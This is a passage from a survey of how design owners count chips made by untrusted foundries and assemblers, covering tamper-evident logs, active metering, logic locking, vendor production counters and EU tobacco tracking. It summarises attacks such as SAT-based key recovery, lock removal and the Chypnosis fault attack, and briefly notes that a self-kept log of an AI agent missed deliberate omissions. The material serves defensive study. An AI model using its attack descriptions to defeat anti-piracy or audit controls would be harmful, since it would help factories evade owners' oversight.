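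Regular commitments provide a second defence. If the owner received a commitment to the first batch before the factory restored the copy, the factory cannot prove that its new log extends the old one. The factory can therefore rewind undetected only as far as the last commitment the owner received. If the owner receives one commitment a month, the factory can rewind up to a month of entries.

A factory can also show different logs to different checkers. It might give the design owner a log of 1,000 units and an export inspector a log of 900, each with valid signatures and proofs. Neither checker can detect this alone. Crosby and Wallach propose that checkers exchange the commitments they receive, or that the log's operator publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Surety, a company that timestamps documents, published its latest hash in a newspaper once a week. If the owner and the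 inspector hold different signed commitments for the same entry number, the two signatures are strong evidence of cheating, because only the factory's key could have produced both. Certicom's log reports could not provide such evidence because they rely on a secret shared with the owner.

Contractors can also store hashes of each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs. If a foundry and an OSAT did this with every shipment of wafers, neither could later rewrite its log without the other's help. This would not stop the two companies from agreeing on a false count from the beginning.

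All of these defences depend on somebody making the checks. Crosby and Wallach stress that a factory can change the entries behind a commitment if it knows nobody will examine that commitment. Each commitment needs some chance of an audit, and at least one auditor must be honest, but not every auditor has to examine every commitment.

### Integrity is not completeness

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) observes that a log's operator may gain by removing an entry later or by never recording it. Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees are good at detecting removal, but they do not help with events that were never logged.

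A tamper-evident log cannot show that every event was logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this for logs of what AI software does. If the operator never logs an event, the signed entries and every outside checkpoint of them are the same as if the event had never happened, so they still pass verification. By the same reasoning, a factory that leaves 100 of its 1,100 units out of the log can still publish the log's root hash in a newspaper and answer every request for a proof.

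*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the AI agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. This was a small test of a different kind of system, but a larger one would be unlikely to give a better result for the self-kept log, because a hash chain checks whether records have changed since they were written, and these had not.

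Numbering has the same limit when the HSM assigns the numbers, because a unit that bypasses the HSM doesn't use up a number. The owner could instead require a record for every position on every wafer. If a wafer has 60 dies, the factory would have to account for all 60, but it could still leave out the whole wafer. Numbering the wafers as they enter production would help only if the factory numbered all of them. The owner would have to keep tracing production back to something that another company counts, such as the blank wafers the foundry buys.

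*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that before calling a set of authentic records complete, a checker must have independent grounds for knowing which records should exist. In Certicom's log, the release of a key gives the checker reason to expect an injection record, but the checker has no reason to expect a record for a unit that never requests a key.

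Wu and colleagues add that a checker cannot derive the list of expected records from the records received, because an omitted event would be missing from both. They allow three verdicts: complete within a stated scope, incomplete, or unknown. By their standard, a production log with no gaps but no outside evidence would be "unknown" as a count of everything the factory made. It could still be complete within a narrower scope, such as the keys one HSM released in March.

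A log can contain an entry for every unit and still be wrong. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that their system cannot keep false entries out. They assume that whoever submits an entry behaves correctly at that moment, which in a factory means trusting the tester. As Kelsey and colleagues write, "Any party that controls a private key can sign anything it pleases." A tester could therefore sign an entry that reports a good unit as scrap.

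Preserving a false record can still be useful, because the factory has to commit to an account before it knows what evidence will turn up. Suppose the factory logs "unit 1,041, scrap" and the unit later appears in a working server. The factory can't change the entry to "shipped" undetected, so it has to explain how a scrapped unit came to be working.

### When an omission becomes detectable

Two factories could give a checker identical logs of 1,000 units even if one made 1,000 units and the other made 1,100. No test of the logs alone can tell the factories apart. The checker needs some evidence outside the log that would be different if a factory made 100 extra units.

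A checker can get evidence about whether the log is complete in three ways. The units may not work until they go through a logged step, someone may have an independent count of the units, or someone may later find an extra unit and check it against the log. If none of these applies, the checker has only the factory's word that the log is complete.

If a unit cannot be used without a logged step, an unlogged unit is useless. Certificate Transparency takes roughly this approach. Log operators issue a signed promise to add each certificate to the log within a set time, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that come without such promises. An attacker can still create a certificate and keep it out of the logs, but those browsers will not accept it. Because a promise can be issued before the certificate is logged, somebody still has to check that the certificate is added.

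In production, the logged step can be the release of a key, and credit then limits the number of unreported units. Let G be the total number of keys that the owner has authorised the HSM to release, and J the number of injections that the factory has reported. The HSM releases no more than G keys, and J of them are in reported units. If each key goes into only one unit, then:

unreported units with a valid key ≤ G − J

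In the earlier example of 10,000 keys and 9,700 reported injections, the limit is 300, not counting the 200 keyed units that were logged but never delivered. If the factory stops reporting after 4,000 injections, the limit is 6,000. The formula holds whether records are missing from the middle or the end of the log, because it depends on the keys released and not on the factory's honesty about them. It fails if somebody copies keys at the tester or rewinds the HSM, since one authorised key can then end up in two units.

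The formula does not count units without keys. The factory can make any number of them after the HSM's credit runs out, and every record will still be in order. A monitor without an HDCP key cannot show protected films, but it can still display a spreadsheet, and some buyers would be satisfied with that. If a product does its main job without the key, credit gives the owner very little protection against overproduction.

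An independent count can reveal unlogged units even if they need no key. Subtracting the logged count L from an independent estimate X of the factory's output gives an estimate of how many units are missing from the log. The accuracy of X determines how large a surplus could escape notice. For a batch of 45,000 dies, an estimate that could be off by 1% might miss 450 unlogged dies.

The estimate must also be independent of the foundry. An estimate that applies the foundry's own yield figure to the number of wafers will agree with the log, because the foundry supplied both the yield figure and the log. An OSAT's count of the dies it received is better evidence if the OSAT is independent of the foundry. Even an accurate total does not show which units are missing or where they went.

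A checker who finds a suspected extra unit can read its chip ID and look it up in the log. An owner with the full log can search for the ID. An inspector with only the log's root hash can ask the factory to prove that the ID is in the log. An honest factory with ten million logged units can do this with one record and 24 hashes. If the factory can't supply them, it has to explain why the unit wasn't logged.

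A unit's absence from the log reveals unreported production only if the factory committed to the log before anyone found the unit. Otherwise the factory could add the missing entry and compute a new root. Each unit's ID must also be hard to copy, because the factory can produce a valid proof for any unit that carries a logged ID.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that a single authenticated event can disprove a claim that something never happened, but supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any such event. The same applies to production logs. One genuine unit with no log entry proves that N is greater than L, but not by how much. If nobody has found such a unit, the reason may be that very few people have looked.

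## Experiments on chips that stay locked until the owner activates them

A design owner can make unlogged chips useless by designing each chip to require a logged activation step. The chip leaves the production line locked, and only the owner can work out the code that unlocks it. Engineers call this active hardware metering. It grew out of passive metering, which identifies chips but does not lock them.

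In passive metering, every chip has its own identity and the owner looks for extra chips. Farinaz Koushanfar proposed an early version in 2001, in which every chip has slightly different circuitry. Like any check of chip IDs, this exposes an extra chip only after somebody finds it. Koushanfar (2012) also wrote in *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* that if the owner creates the differences by programming part of each chip after fabrication, the foundry can build any number of unprogrammed chips and copy the programming from a single working one.

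### A different code for each chip

Alkabani and Koushanfar presented what they called the first active scheme in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007). It uses the circuit that controls the order of a chip's operations. This circuit moves through a fixed set of states and stores the current one in memory cells called flip-flops. A design with 100 states and 30 flip-flops leaves more than a billion combinations of flip-flop values unused. The owner turns unused combinations into extra states connected by a hidden network of routes.

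When a new chip powers up, tiny manufacturing differences between its transistors determine which state it starts in. With 30 flip-flops, the chance of starting in one of the 100 working states is less than one in ten million, so the chip is almost certainly stuck in the extra states. The foundry reads the starting state and sends it to the owner. The owner uses the map of the network to work out a sequence of inputs that leads from that state to the normal starting point. The foundry stores this sequence in the chip, which uses it every time it powers up.

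The foundry receives an unlock code for each chip but never the state diagram needed to work out the codes, and the owner learns how many chips needed one. This also addresses the copied keys that Certicom's production log could not detect. A tester can copy one chip's code into another chip, but the code does not work because the second chip starts in a different state.

Alkabani and Koushanfar simulated the scheme on standard test circuits. On the largest, a lock with 12 extra flip-flops added 0.6% to the area and 1% to the power consumption. On a circuit about a thirtieth of that size, it added 21% to the area and 49% to the power consumption. It slowed only one circuit, which was too small for practical use. A real chip would need a bigger lock, perhaps 100 flip-flops, but they expected the overhead to stay below 1% of the whole design.

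They listed nine kinds of attack, including forcing one chip into another's starting state, and proposed a defence against each. They measured only random guessing, with a limit of one million guesses. The smallest lock opened after about 74,000 to 84,000 guesses on average. When they added states that could not be exited to a slightly larger lock, no simulated attack succeeded. They made no chips, because the quote for a single circuit was $500,000. Koushanfar later built a locked video decoder on a reprogrammable chip and called it the first hardware implementation of active metering.

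### EPIC and logic locking

EPIC, short for "Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits", appeared in 2008. It uses a technique called logic locking, which locks the circuits that do the calculating instead of adding control states. According to *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), the owner picks a random key and replaces some of the design's wires and inverters with XOR gates, each connected to one bit of the key. (An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0.) If the key bit is 0, the gate behaves like a wire, and if it is 1, like an inverter. The right key restores the original circuit, while a wrong one flips signals inside it. The foundry can see the gates in the layout but can't tell which ones replaced inverters.

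The locking gates are part of the mask, so every chip made from that mask has the same lock key. To stop the foundry from reusing this key, each EPIC chip also has its own pair of encryption keys. The owner encrypts the lock key separately for each chip, and a circuit inside the chip decrypts it. The foundry passes the encrypted key to the chip but cannot read it, and the owner can count how many encrypted keys it sends. Rahman and colleagues report that the decryption circuit adds some delay.

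Maes, Schellekens and colleagues (2009) analysed two metering protocols from EPIC's inventors and suggested more secure and more efficient versions of both. They also proposed a simpler protocol based on the physical variations between chips. Roy, Hashemi and colleagues later re-examined a protocol from the 2009 analysis that scrambles the chip's internal data connections, in *Active IC Metering Protocol Security Revisited and Enhanced with Oblivious Transfer*. They looked at replacing parts of it with oblivious transfer, which lets a sender hand over one of several secrets without learning which one.

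### Who decides that a chip has failed

In Koushanfar's design, the foundry tests chips after unlocking them. Rahman and colleagues point out that the foundry can therefore understate its yield and ask for more unlock codes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, the foundry could request 60,000 codes, find 45,000 working dies, report 42,000 and keep 3,000 that the owner has unlocked. The lock lets the owner count the dies accurately but not check the yield. It also prevents a secret extra run, because each extra wafer would need 60 more codes. The owner could also demand that the foundry hand over all 18,000 supposed rejects, as with the keyed units in Certicom's system.

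Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, instead had the owner decide whether each die passed its test. Each die generates a random number, which the foundry sends to the owner. The owner replies with a test key for that die. The foundry applies the key, runs the test and gets a scrambled result that only the owner can interpret. The packaging company goes through the same exchange, and the owner sends the final unlocking key only if the chip passes again.

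The drawback is that the tester must wait for each reply. If it handled one die at a time and each reply took one second, 60,000 dies would add almost 17 hours to the foundry's test. Factories would probably not accept this, for the same reason they disliked requesting keys over a network.

Rahman and colleagues' 2014 version, CSST, replaces the separate exchanges with batches:

1. Each die stores its random number permanently and uses it to lock its functions and scramble its test results. It also encrypts the number so that only the owner can read it.
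2. The foundry tests all the dies and sends the owner their chip IDs, encrypted numbers and scrambled results together.
3. The owner calculates what a healthy die with each number would have produced, and tells the foundry which dies passed.
4. The owner sends the packaging company a new random number that changes the scrambling. The company therefore has to run its own tests and cannot resubmit the foundry's results.
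5. The owner checks the new results and sends one unlocking code for each chip that passed.

If a foundry falsifies test results so that 3,000 good dies appear to fail, those dies now stay locked. The owner sets the count after the final test, when both the number of dies and the yield are known. A packaging company can still claim that some chips broke after it unlocked them, but the owner has their IDs and can ask for the broken chips.

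Rahman and colleagues simulated 40 chips for each of two test circuits. With suitable settings, about half the bits in the scrambled results differed from the true ones, which makes the true results as hard to guess as possible. They calculated that CSST would add between 0.02% and 1.6% to the area of a design with ten million gates, depending on the scrambling circuit. The 2013 version would add 0.02% to 0.03%. They expected much shorter test times but gave no measurements.

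CSST depends on each chip generating a different random number. If a foundry could make two chips generate the same number, one code would unlock both and the owner would see only one request. Rahman and colleagues argue that rerouting the circuits around the number generator would be prohibitively expensive. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) later combined split testing with a lock that changes over time. This version also protects companies that license circuit blocks to the chip's designer.

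### Testing before unlocking

*FORTIS* (Guin, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents a system meant to prevent overproduction of chips and overuse of licensed circuit blocks. *COMA* (Azar, Farahmand and colleagues, 2019) describes how FORTIS works. The foundry puts test values into the registers that will later hold the unlocking key, so it can test for manufacturing defects while the chip is still locked. After the test, the chip sends the owner a signed random number and a temporary encryption key that only the owner can read. The owner checks the signature and returns the unlocking key, encrypted with the temporary key.

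The foundry learns which dies have defects and has no reason to request keys for them. If it reports 42,000 good dies and hides another 3,000, it gets 42,000 keys and the hidden dies stay locked. The owner fixes its count when it issues the keys, after this first test. The foundry could still report some working chips as scrap by claiming that they failed a later test of their full functions.

Azar and colleagues list six weaknesses in FORTIS. The worst for counting chips is that every chip contains the same built-in keys, so the owner cannot tell one chip from another. Software that imitates a chip could therefore request the unlocking key.

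Their own design, COMA, avoids storing the key on the chip. Each activation message works only once and only on one chip. They report that COMA takes up 14% less area than earlier key-management circuits. In one of its two versions, the owner activates a connected device remotely, for example every time it powers up. This lets the owner keep counting chips after they leave the factory and refuse to activate a suspicious one years later, but the device needs a constant connection. Some proposals for run-time licences on AI chips use a similar idea.

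In the other version, the locked chip shares a package with a second chip that holds the key and comes from a trusted factory. The trusted chip can use older technology. If the foundry makes 3,000 extra locked chips, it also needs 3,000 extra trusted chips to unlock them, and the owner can count those at a different company.

*ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) adds a public record to the lock. Every chip gets an entry on a blockchain, a hash chain that many computers store and extend together. The entry contains the chip's production stage, its current owner, a hash of its ID and, if the chip has a lock, an encrypted unlocking key. The public can follow the chip's history, but only its current owner can decrypt the key. Each entry is about 714 bytes, so one entry for each of 45,000 chips would take up about 32 megabytes.

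A chip is first recorded on the blockchain after fabrication, so the blockchain, like any other log, cannot reveal a chip that nobody registered. Only the lock makes such a chip useless. *CITADEL*, the 2025 design by Raj and colleagues, instead uses a cloud database to store chip IDs, unlocking keys and each chip's authorisation status. A controller on the chip can stop other circuits from starting up.

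### Attacks on the key

All of these counts assume that the factory cannot unlock chips by itself. In 2015, two teams seriously weakened that assumption for logic locking by attacking it with SAT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The attacker needs the locked design, which a foundry has, and one working chip, which anyone may be able to buy once the product is on sale.

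*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 paper, explains the principle. The solver looks for an input to which different keys would give different outputs. The working chip's output for that input then rules out every key that would give a different one, which can be a huge number of keys. El Massad and colleagues report that fairly few such inputs were enough to find the correct key, even for designs with up to 128 key bits. The attacks worked on a wide range of locks, including EPIC's.

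A foundry cannot buy a working chip during the first production run, and chips made for a government may never go on sale. El Massad and colleagues therefore tried to recover keys from the locked design alone. Their attack relies on the software that turns a chip's intended functions into an efficient circuit. A wrong key often implies a circuit that this software would not have produced. They tested eight large circuits with two kinds of lock and recovered a significant fraction of the key bits. A partial key does not unlock a chip, but EPIC's inventors had claimed that an attacker could not check a key from the design alone.

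El Massad and colleagues also proposed a repair called Meerkat, which adds the lock while the software is creating the circuit. They proved that a foundry can learn nothing about the key from the resulting design, with what they describe as moderate overhead. The proof does not cover a foundry that also has a working chip.

A foundry that learns the key cannot always use it to make extra chips. If it can load the same key directly into every chip, one successful attack unlocks them all. But if each chip accepts only messages signed by the owner, the foundry would have to alter the chip to load the key.

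### Repairs that protect the key but not the count

After 2015, designers tried to make the solver's work harder with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, in which each wrong key gives a wrong output for only one input pattern. According to *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026), such locks force the attack to eliminate keys one at a time. Finding a 64-bit key could then take up to 18 billion billion rounds.

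This keeps the key secret, but it is a poor defence against overproduction. If a chip with the wrong key fails on only one input pattern in billions of billions, a dishonest factory can load any key and sell the chip, and most buyers would never notice. An owner who wants to limit the number of working chips needs a wrong key to cause obvious failures, but those failures give the solver information about the key.

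CAS-Lock, proposed in 2019, was meant to resolve this conflict. By 2021 another team had published an attack on it and its variants that uses traces the lock leaves in the circuit's structure. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, a 2026 study of a different lock, cites that attack along with others that remove locks or analyse their functions.

Researchers were still developing locks and attacks on them in 2025 and 2026. *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, from 2025, cites several machine-learning attacks that need no working chip, including one on locks their designers had called provably secure. *LockForge*, also from 2025, uses multiple language-model agents to turn papers about locks into code. This should make new locks easier to test against old attacks, and probably also easier to attack.

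The 2026 paper on lightweight cryptography proposes defending chips by combining locking with small ciphers. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs*, also from 2026, proposes using encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. It warns that with traditional locks, a leaked key may expose the complete design. An owner choosing a lock today should therefore make sure that each chip would still need its own authorisation if somebody found the key.

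### Removing the lock

The sceptics' main objection is that a foundry does not need the key. It has the full layout, and Azar and colleagues say it can recover the circuit from this with minimal effort and then change it. A foundry that removes or bypasses the lock can make chips that work without the owner activating them.

Koushanfar replies that a significant change would affect the chip's timing, power consumption and yield. The foundry would have to redo much of the physical design, verify it, fix the errors and make new masks. Koushanfar compares the effort to designing a new chip and concludes that the attack would not be worthwhile. The "provably secure" metering in the paper's title rests partly on this assumption, because the proof covers only the difficulty of finding the unlocking sequence and not that of removing the lock.

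In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) studied how a foundry could add malicious circuits to a finished layout. They say that moving existing circuits to make room is extremely difficult because it can upset the chip's timing, break manufacturing rules and delay delivery, which normally takes about three months. Any of these problems could expose the foundry. But in more than 60 layouts of three real designs, they found that even the effective defences left tens to thousands of ways to add an attack without moving anything. Removing a lock is a different task, and they note that attacks which remove or replace circuits remain largely unexplored. The studies do not support treating a finished layout as unchangeable, though they do not show that a lock is easy to remove.

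The cost argument also depends on the price of the chip. If redesigning a chip and making new masks costs $30 million, that is $10,000 per chip when spread over 3,000 extra chips. Nobody would pay this to copy a $5 controller, but copying an AI processor that sells for $30,000 could still be profitable. A government that wanted the processors for itself might not care about profit. Alkabani and Koushanfar considered wealthy foundries and foreign governments the most likely attackers.

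The stronger argument is that a lock makes overproduction leave more evidence. Without a lock, extra chips come from the same masks as legitimate ones and are physically identical to them. With a lock, the 3,000 good dies that a foundry hides as scrap are useless because they are locked. To make usable extra chips, the foundry needs altered masks and a separate production run, which uses more wafers and machine time. The circuitry of those chips differs from the approved design, so if the owner finds one, the foundry cannot blame a mistake in the yield figures. If the foundry instead used altered masks for the whole order, every chip it delivered would contain this evidence.

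Someone still has to inspect a chip to discover that its lock has been changed. A foundry that makes its own masks, as TSMC can, need not order them from an outside company that might ask questions. Alkabani and Koushanfar also warn that inspecting a finished chip is expensive and that its many layers of dense wiring hide much of what is underneath. An owner who knows where the lock should be can check it more easily than someone searching the entire chip for changes, but first needs a suspect chip.

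Owners can also avoid giving one foundry the full layout. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted foundry adds the rest. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* mentions successful trials with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5%. But the two foundries must have compatible processes and be willing to work together. Researchers also disagree about how much of the missing wiring the first foundry can guess, with some reporting almost perfect reconstruction and others only marginal success.

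### Where the lock has to be

A lock, like an HDCP key, gives little protection if buyers don't need what it controls. An AI processor whose lock disabled only its video decoder could still train models. An ID circuit separate from the chip's functions also gives little protection because, as Alkabani and Koushanfar point out, it is easy to tamper with or remove. They put their own lock in the control circuit, which determines whether the chip can start, and mix the added parts with the original ones to make them hard to separate. Certicom's key, which the owner splits among contractors, also depends on a circuit in a path that the chip needs to work.

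Locks can slow a chip down, which gives engineers a reason to put them in less important places. CSST inserts its XOR gates only where signals have time to spare. The gates can still cause obvious failures if important calculations pass through them, but the owner should check this by running the product's main tasks on a locked chip, because a chip that gives the wrong answer in a factory test may still be good enough for some buyers.

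The owner also has to consider where the chip stores its key. El Massad and colleagues say that logic locking relies on a memory that nobody can read by taking the chip apart. Azar and colleagues note that some foundries do not offer a suitable memory, and that those available may not have been fully tested against attacks. The foundry that the owner distrusts would also build this memory.

A board assembler has far fewer ways to defeat a lock because it receives finished chips and cannot change their masks. If the chips arrive locked, it needs a code for each one. If they arrive unlocked, it can build only as many working boards as it has chips. To build more, it has to claim that good boards failed, take chips from real scrap or buy them elsewhere. The owner can limit the first two by counting the chips it sends and requiring the assembler to return failed boards with their chips still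 attached.

The assembler could try to break into the chips physically, but Alkabani and Koushanfar note that it would have to probe each chip individually. A foundry, by contrast, can make thousands of unlocked chips from one successfully altered mask. The owner loses this protection against the assembler if all the chips share a key that anyone can load, because the assembler then has to break into only one. The owner also loses it by locking a part that the assembler can replace, such as a separate security chip on the board, if the main processor works without that part.

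## Production counters in commercial and government use

Several chip makers sell production counters that control what gets loaded into a chip. An assembler can buy ordinary programmable chips and build as many boards as it likes, but the boards are useless without the design owner's program. The owner can send that program encrypted and have a hardware security module (HSM) at the factory unlock it for one chip at a time, count the chips, and stop at a limit.

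### One job with Microchip's counter

The American company Microchip makes field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuitry the customer configures after manufacture by loading a file. A blank FPGA does nothing useful, so controlling the file is a good way to control production. When Microsemi, now part of Microchip, launched its Secure Production Programming Solution (SPPS), it promised to prevent overbuilding and provide an audit trail of the devices programmed (EEJournal, 2016). Microchip's *Secure Production Programming Solution (SPPS) User Guide* (2025) describes the current version.

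Suppose an owner orders 10,000 boards with one FPGA each. The owner has one HSM and the factory has another. The job then runs as follows:

1. The owner's HSM generates the keys, and the owner's engineer creates a "ticket" that sets how many times the factory may program a chip. The engineer might allow 10,050, to leave room for failures.
2. The owner sends the factory a request file. The factory's HSM answers it, and the owner loads the answer into the job. This ties the ticket to that one physical HSM, so the factory can't run the same job on a second one.
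3. The owner sends the encrypted design and the ticket. The factory's HSM stores the limit in its own memory.
4. An operator connects a board. The programming software checks a certificate in the FPGA to confirm that Microchip made it, and reads its serial number.
5. The HSM produces an authorisation code for that FPGA and lowers the remaining count by one. The code contains the key to the design, encrypted so that only that FPGA can read it.
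6. The FPGA recovers the key, decrypts the design and erases the key when programming ends.
7. If the owner requested it, the FPGA returns a certificate of conformance, which contains fingerprints of what it now holds.
8. At the end of the job, the HSM deletes the ticket and issues a job-end certificate to prove it. The owner's HSM can check this certificate.

Step 5 avoids the main weakness of Certicom's basic design, in which the factory's tester handles readable keys and can copy them. In step 5, the tester only relays a code that works in a single FPGA. This is possible because Microchip gives each FPGA its own secret before the assembler receives the chip.

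Because the HSM has limited memory, it keeps most of its data encrypted on the disk of an ordinary PC, which the factory could copy and restore. The counters stay inside the HSM, so restoring an old copy of the disk does not restore the quota.

The job-end certificate deals with the last batch, when a contractor has little reason to keep reporting. If the factory has used 10,040 of its 10,050 permissions, the certificate shows that the factory can no longer use the other ten.

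That still leaves 40 permissions with no delivered board. The HSM counts attempts, so some of the 40 may be second attempts on FPGAs that failed the first time. If the owner receives 10,030 certificates of conformance but only 10,000 boards, at least 30 programmed FPGAs are missing, and the owner can ask for them. But the certificates are stored on the factory's PC, and a dishonest factory could withhold some, so the owner knows only that the factory programmed between 10,030 and 10,040 FPGAs.

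Like Certicom's log reports, the certificate of conformance relies on a shared secret, so an outside inspector would have to trust the owner to check it.

Much of this protection is optional, so an owner who uses Microchip's production tools may still have no counter. The owner can switch off the limit on a ticket, choose not to request certificates of conformance, and skip the final check. Microchip's *Manufacturing Flows* also describes a way to program the same chips without HSMs, and it does not list overbuild protection among that method's features.

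The guide is also inconsistent about fake chips. It says in one place that a failed authenticity check aborts programming, and in another that it triggers a warning. This probably matters less with most of the newer chips, because the HSM itself verifies the chip's certificate before encrypting anything for it.

Microchip's *Prevent Overbuilding and Cloning* lists the cheaper of the company's two HSMs at $9,999 and recommends that customers buy two. Together they add about $2 to the cost of each board in this order, and the customer can reuse them for later orders.

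### ST's card and Silicon Labs' keyed chips

STMicroelectronics, a European chip maker, puts the production counter on a smart card. Its customers use STM32 microcontrollers, small processors that run a product's built-in software, or firmware. *SFI*, the company's guide to its secure installation system, gives the system's two aims as keeping the firmware secret from the contract manufacturer and preventing overproduction. The manufacturer buys the blank microcontrollers, so the firmware's owner can't limit output by limiting the supply of chips.

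According to STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to secure firmware install (SFI) for STM32 MCUs*, the owner stores the firmware key and a maximum number of installations on the card, then sends the card to the factory. For each microcontroller, the card checks the chip's certificate, encrypts the firmware key for that chip alone and counts one installation. STMicroelectronics states that the first version of the card permanently deactivates itself after the last permitted installation. A copy of the second version's data sheet on Manuals.plus lists models with limits from 25 to 1,000,000 installations.

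ST tells owners to use a new key, and therefore a new card, for every firmware release. It gives secrecy as the reason, but the rule also helps enforce the production limit. If the key stayed the same, a card with 3,000 unused installations could unlock the new firmware too. Even with a new key, the old card can still install the old firmware, which many buyers would accept, so owners should ask for cards with unused installations back.

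Both systems count how often the factory unlocks an encrypted file. If somebody steals the unencrypted version, the factory can load it into any number of blank chips without using the HSM. Microchip's guide treats the owner's design and operations departments as trusted, so an employee there could defeat the counter at every factory the owner uses.

Silicon Labs, an American maker of wireless chips, adds keys and certificates to its chips at its own factories, before the assembler receives them. It can also give a customer's chips their own part number. According to Silicon Labs' *Custom Part Manufacturing Services (CPMS)*, the customer can then see exactly how many parts its contract manufacturers order.

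The order count comes from a company with no obvious reason to help the assembler hide units, but it covers chips, and the owner wants a count of finished products. If an assembler orders 10,600 chips for 10,000 products, the other 600 may be in a storeroom, in the scrap bin or in products on the grey market. With Microchip's system, spare chips are harmless because they are blank and the quota is used up. A spare chip from Silicon Labs may already contain a valid certificate, so a product built around it could pass as genuine. The owner should therefore count leftover chips as carefully as finished products.

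A fourth approach is to count certificates as the factory issues them. Keyfactor's *Solution Summary* describes an appliance in the contract manufacturer's plant that issues a certificate to each device and keeps a count. The owner can switch the appliance off remotely, and it does not need a constant internet connection. Keyfactor recommends it for factories in China, where the company says regulations can prevent a plant from connecting to a certificate system in the United States or Europe.

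### Certicom's customers

Certicom has published an account of its installation at Micronas, which made chips for televisions and cars. Micronas had to put HDCP keys into its chips at its own plant in Germany and at a contractor's plant in Singapore. It worried that a key might be used twice and that keys might leak from the contractor's site.

Certicom installed the controller in Germany and two factory servers at each plant. Micronas's staff could watch key consumption at both plants on one screen, and could change each server's credit or disable the server. The German servers were in a secure room on the production floor, and the Singapore servers connected to Germany over an encrypted link.

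Near the end of the project, Certicom's consultants also toured the Singapore plant, interviewed senior managers and wrote a risk assessment. This was a sensible addition because the log cannot show whether someone could carry a tray of chips out of the building. However, the consultants worked for the company that had sold the system, and the account includes none of their findings.

Certicom claims that the system greatly reduced the risk of cloning and theft, but it gives no production results and does not report how many keys went missing before or after the installation. Certicom says that splitting keys between two test stages and encrypting them all the way into the chip both require an additional product. Without that encryption, the tester can still copy keys, which was Micronas's first concern.

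In 2023, BlackBerry Certicom described a stricter system used by a later customer, a large smartphone maker it did not name. Each phone's main processor left the chip maker with its own secret key, and the phone maker then supplied a bundle of data that only that processor could decrypt. The assembler's test equipment also needed permission from the phone maker's server before it could work on a board. The phone maker could stop production by withholding bundles and permissions.

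The phone maker also checked each phone when a customer first switched it on. The phone had to prove its identity and send a signed fingerprint of its configuration, which the phone maker compared with the factory's record. An assembler that reported a finished phone as scrap would have trouble selling it if the phone maker had blocked that phone's identity. This check only works for a product that is worth little without its network. BlackBerry Certicom states that the phone maker could control how many phones a contractor built, but again gives no figures.

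### What outsiders have tested

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from the companies that sell them. Microchip advertises "no more overbuilding" and savings of millions of dollars, but does not name a factory where the number of extra units fell. Even an honest vendor would find it hard to measure such a drop, because an owner who never knew how many extra units a factory was making can't say how many the counter prevented.

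Independent reviews have covered parts of the systems. The HSMs that Microchip uses have a FIPS 140-2 certificate, but the counting depends on Microchip's firmware inside them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed a method for building cryptographic products on Microchip's PolarFire FPGAs. Microchip publicised the result, but the review concerned products built with the chips, not the production counter.

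Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a backdoor in an older family of FPGAs from the same product line. According to Evertiq, they extracted the key protecting the backdoor in about a day and claimed that the backdoor could be used to reprogram the chip. Microsemi replied that it was an internal test facility, disabled in every chip the company shipped. The attack predates the production counter, but in its 2025 guide, Microchip still instructs owners to select a setting that protects access to the factory test mode.

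A more recent attack, Chypnosis, lowers a chip's supply voltage until the chip freezes, so that an attacker can try to read the secrets it holds. Microchip disclosed in September 2025 that the attack affects its PolarFire SoC chips. The company considers key theft during programming extremely unlikely, partly because programming is rare and usually happens in a trusted location.

That second reason does not apply to an owner who bought the counter because the factory is untrusted. The other reason, that the chip derives its keys in several layers, may well be enough on its own. Microchip advises customers to add a clock monitor and a reset circuit to their own designs. The researchers confirmed that this works, but it is of limited use in an untrusted factory because a blank chip doesn't yet contain the customer's design. Neither attack demonstrated a way to exceed a production quota, and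 none of the published reviews was designed to test whether a factory could.

### Counting cigarettes in the European Union

Governments face the same problem when they tax goods by quantity. A cigarette factory that makes 1,100 packs and declares 1,000 avoids paying tax on 100 packs. To address this, the EU has required a unique code on every pack since 2019.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574*, each member state appoints an independent organisation to issue codes for tobacco packs. The manufacturer requests codes for a specific product, machine, intended market and shipping route. The issuer has two working days to generate them, and must send them to a central record before sending them to the manufacturer. The state therefore has a list of every code that could appear on a pack, much as a design owner has a list of the keys it sent to a factory. The manufacturer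 then adds the date and hour of production to each code.

Unused codes expire after six months, which stops a factory from building up a stock of them. Some key injection systems could usefully copy this rule. Issuers can charge manufacturers for the codes, but the fees must be proportionate to the number issued.

The factory must check that each code is readable as soon as it is applied to the pack. An "anti-tampering device", as the European Commission defines it, records this check in a video or log file that the manufacturer cannot alter. An independent company must supply and install the device and declare to the authorities that the device meets the rules. The manufacturer must keep the records available for nine months and give member states full access on request. Smaller firms had until 2020 or 2021 to comply, and the original rules exempted fully manual production.

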